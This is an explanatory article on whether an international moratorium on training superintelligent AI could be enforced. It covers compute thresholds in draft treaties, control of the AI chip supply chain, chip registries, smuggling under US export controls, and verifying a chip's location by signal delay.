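# Could a global moratorium on training superintelligent AI be enforced?

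## What would a moratorium forbid, and what would enforcing it require?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, and several groups of researchers and campaigners want governments to stop anyone from trying. They propose a moratorium, an international ban on training AI systems beyond an agreed limit until agreed conditions are met. No such ban exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest lifting a ban only once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They think that might take decades.

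The main worry behind these proposals is that humans could lose control of AI. A modern AI system's behaviour emerges from an automated process rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can fully inspect the result. A system that outclassed humans and pursued goals its makers never intended might, on this view, permanently disempower humanity. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Even someone who shares the worry may doubt that a moratorium would help, because if only the cautious obey it, everyone else carries on. Without enforcement, it would mostly change who builds superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped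 alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with a user's input. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training is the computation that sets these weights. The computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with pre-training on huge, general datasets, then use post-training to adjust the model for particular tasks or habits. A single such computation is called a training run.

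Inference means running an existing model to get answers or actions from it, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. Unlike training, it doesn't change the model's weights. Moratorium proposals mainly target training, so most ordinary use of existing models could continue.

Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors built for large-scale arithmetic. This arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. People often write both as "FLOPs", which makes them easy to confuse.

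The yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second in the 16-bit number format that AI developers commonly use. An H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match one H100's performance, so a building with 1,000 newer, faster chips may hold several thousand H100-equivalents. No chip sustains its rated speed during training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data and for other chips. The fraction of its rated speed that it achieves is called its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable working figure.

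### Why the proposals count computation

Scher and colleagues ban artificial superintelligence in the first article of their draft. They define it as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is almost useless to inspectors, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and waiting until they are certain that a model meets the definition would be too late. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this beforehand.

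Testing models after training does not solve this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. It recommends a compute threshold instead, an amount of computation above which a training run is banned or monitored. Developers have to plan in advance how much computation a run will use, so an authority can ask for that figure before the run starts.

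A limit on training computation also gives inspectors something physical to count, because training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) that limiting the abilities of unpredictable software worldwide looks virtually impossible, while the computation behind it is "much, much easier to control". MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the organisation behind the Scher draft, says the draft targets hardware because software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

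Under the draft, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended or argue about whether the model would have been dangerous. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent from arms control. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so the parties did not have to argue about which bombs were too large.

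Computation is still an imperfect stand-in for capability, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models unless it were lowered. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model trained with less computation matches an older one on broad capability tests. A limit based only on computation would also cover large runs that pose no threat, which is why the drafts need exemptions, and it would miss a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

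### The MIRI draft in detail

Scher and his co-authors David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They call its numbers best guesses, but it is still the most convenient example because it specifies details that other proposals leave open.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join later. At first, only those two countries would sit on its Executive Council, which would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how they are used and collect intelligence from member states. Either council member could veto its decisions. Its director-general could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

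The central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it and provide the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site. The code may use only techniques from an official whitelist. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model partway through and can halt the run based on what it finds. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission. The Technical Body can also grant exemptions, for instance to self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

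Companies passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art as of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The ban would therefore forbid developers from doing training runs as large as those their competitors have already completed. Scher and colleagues say the limit is low to leave a safety margin in case algorithms improve. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to meet the agreed limits.

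Models trained before the agreement need a separate rule. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recover all those copies. The draft lets people keep running these models but bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so that developers can't avoid the limit by resuming an old model's original training.

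Scher and colleagues left inference alone because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing systems could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. That assessment is more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since. They say that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means.

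#### The sixteen-chip rule

Inspectors cannot monitor every chip, so the draft exempts small clusters. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, which is a declared data centre whose chips are open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Owners would keep their chips, but a firm with a small cluster above the limit might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

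The figure of 16 makes sense only next to the training limits, because a cap on speed is also a cap on how much anyone can compute in a reasonable time. Take 16 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation:

- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.
- Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: a hundred times as long, or about five years.

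So the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold within a month, but would have to run the cluster continuously for years to reach the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast. They call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which is fair, since two years is a long wait but a determined owner might accept it.

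Nothing physical stops an owner from buying several clusters of 16 and splitting the work among them. The draft addresses this by counting chips as a single cluster if they share a location, work on a task together, or have connections between their machines that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, which is faster than an ordinary internet line. A separate limit on the cluster's total memory makes it harder to spread a big model over small sites. These rules define the offence precisely, but enforcing them would still require someone to detect violations.

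#### Research and inspections

A ban on large training runs would achieve little if developers kept getting more capability out of each computing operation. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, techniques for spreading training across many places, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research to allow under supervision and which to ban entirely. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

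To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because, by their estimate, the top AI companies have only on the order of 5,000 researchers. They also concede that a few people exploring a different approach to machine intelligence on ordinary hardware could escape notice. Inspectors would find this part of the draft the hardest to verify because it concerns what people know and write, which leaves no large stock of equipment to inspect.

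The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Once the council calls for one, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours, though each country can face at most 20 a year. But the council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. An earlier text from the same project, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), let a simple majority of its 15-seat council order an inspection, so no single country could block one.

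Scher and colleagues accept the veto to get two rivals to sign, and rely on other sources of information. Both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the Technical Body collects, unfiltered. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum. Whether these sources make up for the lost power to inspect depends on how much intelligence services can learn without entering a site.

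### How high should the limit be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which give specific numbers. One of the eight is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The first two columns of figures below come from *How to Catch a GPU*. The last two are calculated, and show how many H100s a violator would need to reach the banned amount of compute in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and what those chips would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

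| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring from (FLOP) | H100s to reach the ban in 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 290 | $9 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no figure | about 2,900 | $90 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 290,000 | $9 billion |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 290,000 | $9 billion |

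The rows are not fully comparable. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny, so the table makes their number look firmer than it is. Aguirre's cap in *Keep the Future Human* applies to all the computation that goes into a model's output, and he adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at their full rating. Miotti and colleagues set a speed limit of a tenth of that. Speed limits also restrict inference, so a developer could run even a legally trained model only so fast. The MIRI draft has no fixed speed limit, though it lets the Technical Body slow chips down where that helps inspectors tell inference from training.

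Even so, the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, which matters a great deal for enforcement. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a few months would take billions of dollars and one of the world's largest data centres. Only a few states and companies could try, and the attempt would be hard to hide. Breaking a ban at 10^24 FLOP would cost about as much as an expensive house or two in Manhattan, which many more people could afford. The higher limit is therefore better if the only concern is how easily inspectors could catch violators.

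The low limit also leaves a margin for error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for conservative numbers because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system takes. Suppose it takes 10^27 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, someone who secretly trained a model at twice the legal limit would have broken the law but built nothing very alarming, and inspectors would still have a margin of several hundredfold before a missed violation became a catastrophe. If the ban itself were set at 10^27, they would have no such margin. An older proposal for an international treaty to implement a global compute cap set a similarly low limit, with a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and regulation starting at 10^21.

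Inspectors may well be unable to catch every training run above a legal limit of 10^24 FLOP. A moratorium could still work if they caught every run big enough to be dangerous, provided that dangerous runs stay large.

### Three tasks, and a fourth

Someone has to enforce whatever numerical limit the parties choose. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory derive three tasks from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking the agreement has to be under control.

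Enforcing a moratorium would require tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, so that none is diverted to an unknown buyer. It would also require monitoring the chips in those facilities so that nobody uses them for a forbidden training run. Alternatively, factories could build chips that can run models but cannot train them. Finally, inspectors would have to find existing chips that nobody has declared.

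The three tasks depend on one another. If controls on new chips worked perfectly, the search for hidden ones would be needed only for the first months, because the hidden stock could not grow, but if some new chips escape the controls, the search has to continue indefinitely. Whoever finds a hidden chip must then dismantle it or move it to a monitored facility and keep watch there. Even excellent monitoring of declared data centres provides little assurance if the forbidden training run is happening elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus mostly on monitoring known chips and less on the other two tasks. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less hardware.

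They list several limits to their analysis. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It also covers only what is technically possible, not whether laws, commercial interests or national sovereignty would get in the way first. Nor does it explain how the United States and China would each make sure that the other was policing its own territory honestly.

Koopmanschap and Barten's list stops at detection. Its largest omission is the response to a violation, which has to be added as a fourth task. Under the MIRI draft, the response can begin with tighter monitoring or an order to give up hardware, then move to sanctions. At the extreme, the draft permits "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on the offending facility.

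The response to violations matters because an agreement can prevent them in two ways, denial and deterrence, and deterrence depends on punishment. Denial withholds the means to violate, so a developer without chips cannot train, whatever it wants. Deterrence makes the expected punishment outweigh the gain. Controlling new chips works almost entirely by denial. Monitoring and searches also deny something, since inspectors can shut down what they find, but much of their value lies in the threat of getting caught, which won't deter anyone if violations go unpunished.

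Any response also has to come within the breakout time, which is the time a violator would need to get from permitted capabilities to dangerous ones. Under the MIRI draft, the council learns of a complaint at the same time as the accused government, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining country can ask the council to help adjudicate. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, about the scale of the largest sites that Scher and colleagues describe, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. Its operators could pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours, long before the acknowledgement was due. Diplomacy would be too slow for sites like this one, and the first response would have to come from inspectors in the building with the authority to cut the power. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same machines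 would take more than nine months, which leaves time for complaints, sanctions and other measures. How long the responders would really have depends on how much computation a dangerous system takes, which nobody knows.

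## Can AI chips be controlled from the factory onward?

Very few companies can make AI chips, so governments would have only a few factories to watch if they wanted to keep new chips from unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this part of enforcement technically feasible today, because in the worst case governments could halt production. It is harder to follow chips after they leave the factory and to account for the millions that companies have already sold.

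### From lithography machine to data centre

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits layer by layer by projecting light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and probably nobody else could, according to *Building the Pause Button* by the campaign group PauseAI.

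TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's machines to make almost all advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

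After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Server manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, which go to data centres all over the world, often through distributors.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What an inspector could count | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Machines delivered and where they stand | Make AI chips on older machines |
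| Processors | TSMC | Wafers started and working processors cut from them | Report good processors as scrap |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer | Divert memory to another chip maker |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished AI chips, by serial number | Package chips at an undeclared plant |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Chips installed and servers shipped | Sell to a front company |

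Counts from different stages of production can be checked against one another. Some processors on every wafer are defective, so a dishonest factory could blame defects for missing processors. But each chip design uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so anyone who hid finished chips would also have to hide the matching memory.

Outsiders can already make rough counts of this kind. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much of the world's supply of three components the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The components are high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's most advanced wafers and TSMC's packaging wafers. Inspectors with access to production records could replace these estimates with exact figures.

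Packaging is probably the best single stage at which to count AI chips. TSMC makes phone and AI processors with much of the same equipment, so inspectors could not tell from wafer counts alone how many AI chips it makes. But phones do not need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and a finished AI chip is easy to recognise. Inspectors would still have to watch for unusual designs. PauseAI notes that the company Groq has made AI chips with a much older manufacturing process that does not require EUV machines.

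### How a registry would work

A registry would assign each chip a serial number and record who holds it and where. Koopmanschap and Barten want tracking to start at fabrication and continue through testing and packaging until the chip is installed in a monitored facility. Seller and buyer would both report each transfer. If only one did, officials would know which shipment to investigate. By default, officials would refuse any transfer to a buyer outside the monitored system. Owners would also have to hand in broken chips. Otherwise, they could claim that any missing chip had failed.

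Reports are only useful if someone checks them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes audits that governments could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that none are removed.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every chip. Suppose an owner has secretly removed 1,000 chips from a site that should have 100,000. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the owner removed only 290, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, inspectors would have to check about 1,000 chips for nearly the same chance. The owner might also put fakes in the empty slots, so inspectors would need electronic proof of a chip's identity as well as a printed label.

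Because a registry cannot cover a factory that refuses to cooperate, Koopmanschap and Barten would have governments halt production at any factory whose output they cannot track. Both writers consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now, because the plants are too large and complex. PauseAI says a modern plant costs $10 billion to $20 billion. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Governments might also be able to close a factory without entering it, since PauseAI reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case someone invades Taiwan.

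Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. Better distributed training methods could let many modest sites do the work of a large one, but their operators would still need to obtain the chips.

### China's own supply chain

China is trying to build a supply chain that does not depend on these companies. Export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older equipment. PauseAI describes SMIC's yields as low. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series.

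Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reach a similar figure using assumptions they call very aggressive. They put Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Huawei's production grows more slowly than Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

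The main obstacle to Chinese AI chip production is memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's processor production would no longer be the bottleneck once it expanded. Inspectors who wanted to limit Chinese AI chips could therefore learn a lot about production by counting high-bandwidth memory.

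This output could still enable a violation, even though it is far behind Nvidia's. In CFR's scenario, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026. If each performed half as well as an H100, together they would equal a million H100s, more than three times what a violator would need to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. This estimate is deliberately high, but even a tenth of it would matter under the lower limits. A treaty would therefore need inspectors in SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's.

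A chip maker with a stockpile of parts can also keep assembling chips long after its supplier stops delivering. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei relied on a large stock of TSMC-made processors through 2024 and 2025. The registry would have to include unassembled processors and memory from the first day, or a country could prepare for the treaty by stockpiling them.

### The chips that already exist

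Even perfect control of new production would not cover the chips that companies have already bought. Using data from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips worldwide and report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with only 15% of the total.

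These figures are in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. In the third quarter of 2026, for instance, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents.

The word "traced" can also mislead, because Epoch AI has no list of serial numbers. It starts with sales revenue, then uses company statements, investment figures and analysts' estimates to work out how much each big customer bought. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added around a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled to China. These estimates help show which companies to ask, but they cannot prove that no chips are missing.

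Chips in the "Other" category are not necessarily hidden either. Epoch AI thinks that much of this category belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. It also includes Tesla, which disclosed the equivalent of 120,000 H100s to its investors in 2025, and national computing projects in countries such as France, Canada and Singapore. Most of these owners advertise their services or publish accounts, and would presumably register if the law required it. The catalogue's figure of 15% is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources.

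Governments could do much better than that, because they can compel companies to hand over sales records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Of all the AI computing power added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Two governments and five companies could therefore register most of the existing stock of AI chips fairly quickly, if they wanted to.

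Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Some would be in ordinary businesses with poor records, but others would be hidden. Known owners could also hide some of their chips, so the million is a rough guide to the size of the problem, not an upper limit.

A million H100-equivalents would be a small and shrinking share of the world's stock, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A million would be enough for about three violators to each reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or for more than 3,000 to each reach 10^24.

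### Smuggling under US export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can control where chips go after they leave the factory, and the results are not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

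Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, this gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volumes they seem to handle, and gives about 700,000.

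The two results agree fairly well, but nobody has measured how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's best guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, had earlier estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so its result is not fully independent confirmation of CNAS's.

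#### How the cases came to light

In the largest prosecution, the US charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro in 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that redirected them to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers were equivalent to about 141,000 H100 chips. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The front company could not have stored or used so many servers, and brokers passed most of them on. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to this buyer long before the indictment.

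A much smaller US case, against the company Hao Global, ended in a plea deal. It involved 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. These chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days in a hidden data centre.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The suspicion that the other 50,000 went to China is unproven. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, has since found that Megaspeed has a complex ownership structure and that its owners may have links to China. With a registry, inspectors could have compared purchases with installed chips every few months and demanded an explanation much sooner.

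A single inspection can still fail to catch diversion. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI nevertheless counts those chips among the ones diverted to China.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Small sales leave fewer traces, but some appear in public records. C4ADS found Chinese government documents showing that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of larger contracts. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with the estimated total.

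Comparing two countries' customs records can also reveal signs of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show who sold them or where they are now.

### What would change if China joined

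The export controls had to work without China's help. It is legal to sell restricted chips inside China, so traders can advertise them openly. In 2024, *New York Times* reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. If China agreed to enforce a moratorium, it would have to close this market. Its customs officers could also share import records as shipments arrived, so a mismatch with Malaysia's figures would show up within weeks.

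Demand for smuggled chips would probably fall as well. A Chinese company that buys them today may just want more computing power than it can get legally. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it could run existing models on the same chips in a monitored facility. Companies that already own smuggled chips might still be afraid to register them, so the treaty would need an amnesty.

A global registry would still need every country that imports AI chips or lets them pass through its ports to help monitor shipments. The front companies and brokers were mostly outside China, and several smuggling routes ran through countries with no strong reason to police them. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia formed a task force and promised tighter rules. States outside the treaty would also remain possible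 customers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on trade with Russia as well as China.

If China joined, each government would also be responsible for registering its own chips, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding some. The export controls never had to solve this problem. A government could hide chips more easily than a smuggler can, because it commands the customs officers whom a smuggler has to deceive. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to check the registers, and they could compare them with the production records of TSMC and the memory makers. Those records would be less helpful for chips made entirely in China, which is another reason to put inspectors in Chinese factories early.

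A moratorium with a higher limit on training compute could tolerate more smuggling. If the treaty prevented 99% of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, 6,600 H100-equivalents would get through instead of 660,000. A violator who collected all of them would need about 12 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves plenty of time to find the chips. But the same number of chips would allow more than 20 separate violators to each reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would have to notice the loss of a few hundred chips within weeks. An audit every few months would be too slow unless the chips could automatically signal that they had been moved.

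## Can a chip report its own location?

A chip cannot reliably work out where it is, but it can prove that it is close to a particular server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly to the server must be nearby. Inspectors could run this check every day and notice within a day or so, rather than at the next audit, if several hundred chips left a monitored facility.

The usual starting point for the idea is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed the method from researchers who wanted to catch cloud storage providers that moved customers' data abroad to save money.

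### From reply time to distance

The method needs a secret key inside each chip and a network of trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks. The landmarks hold a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce one. A single measurement goes like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
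3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The chip's distance d is at most c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The time is halved because the signal travels both ways. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light travels only about 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit holds for any connection. A fast radio or laser link could in principle let the chip be more than 1,000 km away, though almost all internet traffic travels by cable.

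Most chips are much closer than their limit because signing and indirect cable routes delay the reply. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the number adds 100 km to the fibre limit. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki instead of 7,500 km. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away.

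All these errors make the chip look farther away than it is. So does any delay the owner adds deliberately, by holding back the reply or sending it through another country. A deadline for replying to the landmarks can therefore put the burden of proof on the owner. The chip passes if its reply arrives in time, and otherwise someone has to investigate.

IAPS illustrates this with measured internet delays. A landmark in Osaka checks a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way and can travel at most 933 km through fibre in that time, so the chip can't be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds each way. The limit would then be 4,848 km, and because much of China is within that distance of Osaka, officials would have a reason to investigate.

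Under the vacuum limit, the honest reply from Tokyo would allow a distance of about 1,400 km from Osaka, so it would not rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km away. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expects honest chips to fail the check often under this limit, perhaps more than half of the time. The fibre limit is probably good enough against smugglers. Rival governments that suspected each other of building special links would want the vacuum limit, but it would be usable only with landmarks much closer to the chips.

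### Several landmarks

One landmark can only place a chip inside a circle. If a second landmark in another direction also gets a quick reply, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, and each further landmark can shrink that area.

An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to do this. The landmarks first measure delays among themselves to establish how delay relates to distance in their region. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, since network traffic probably delayed the slower replies. The system flags a chip only if the readings stay suspicious over hours or days. The note cites tests that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful.

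These finer estimates lack the physical guarantee. They depend on the chip's connection being about as slow as the ordinary internet, so a faster private line could make a chip look nearer than it is. An owner could also shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected. Inspectors should therefore rely on the overlapping circles for evidence and use the finer estimates only to decide where to investigate.

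The landmarks need protection too. In another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give better precision there, but the Chinese military could tamper with them. China would have the same objection to landmarks in the United States. The two governments could run the landmarks jointly, and some methods still work when a minority of landmarks send false data.

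Location checks would be affordable. IAPS thinks several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. It estimates that each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so forty would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. Paying investigators to follow up late replies would soon cost more than the servers.

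A moratorium would require the method to be more precise than export controls do. Export officials mainly need to know that a chip is not in China. Under the MIRI draft, China and the United States would both hold large numbers of legal chips, and the method would have to show whether each chip was still in its monitored facility. With an error of 100 km, an owner could move chips to a warehouse across the city without failing the test.

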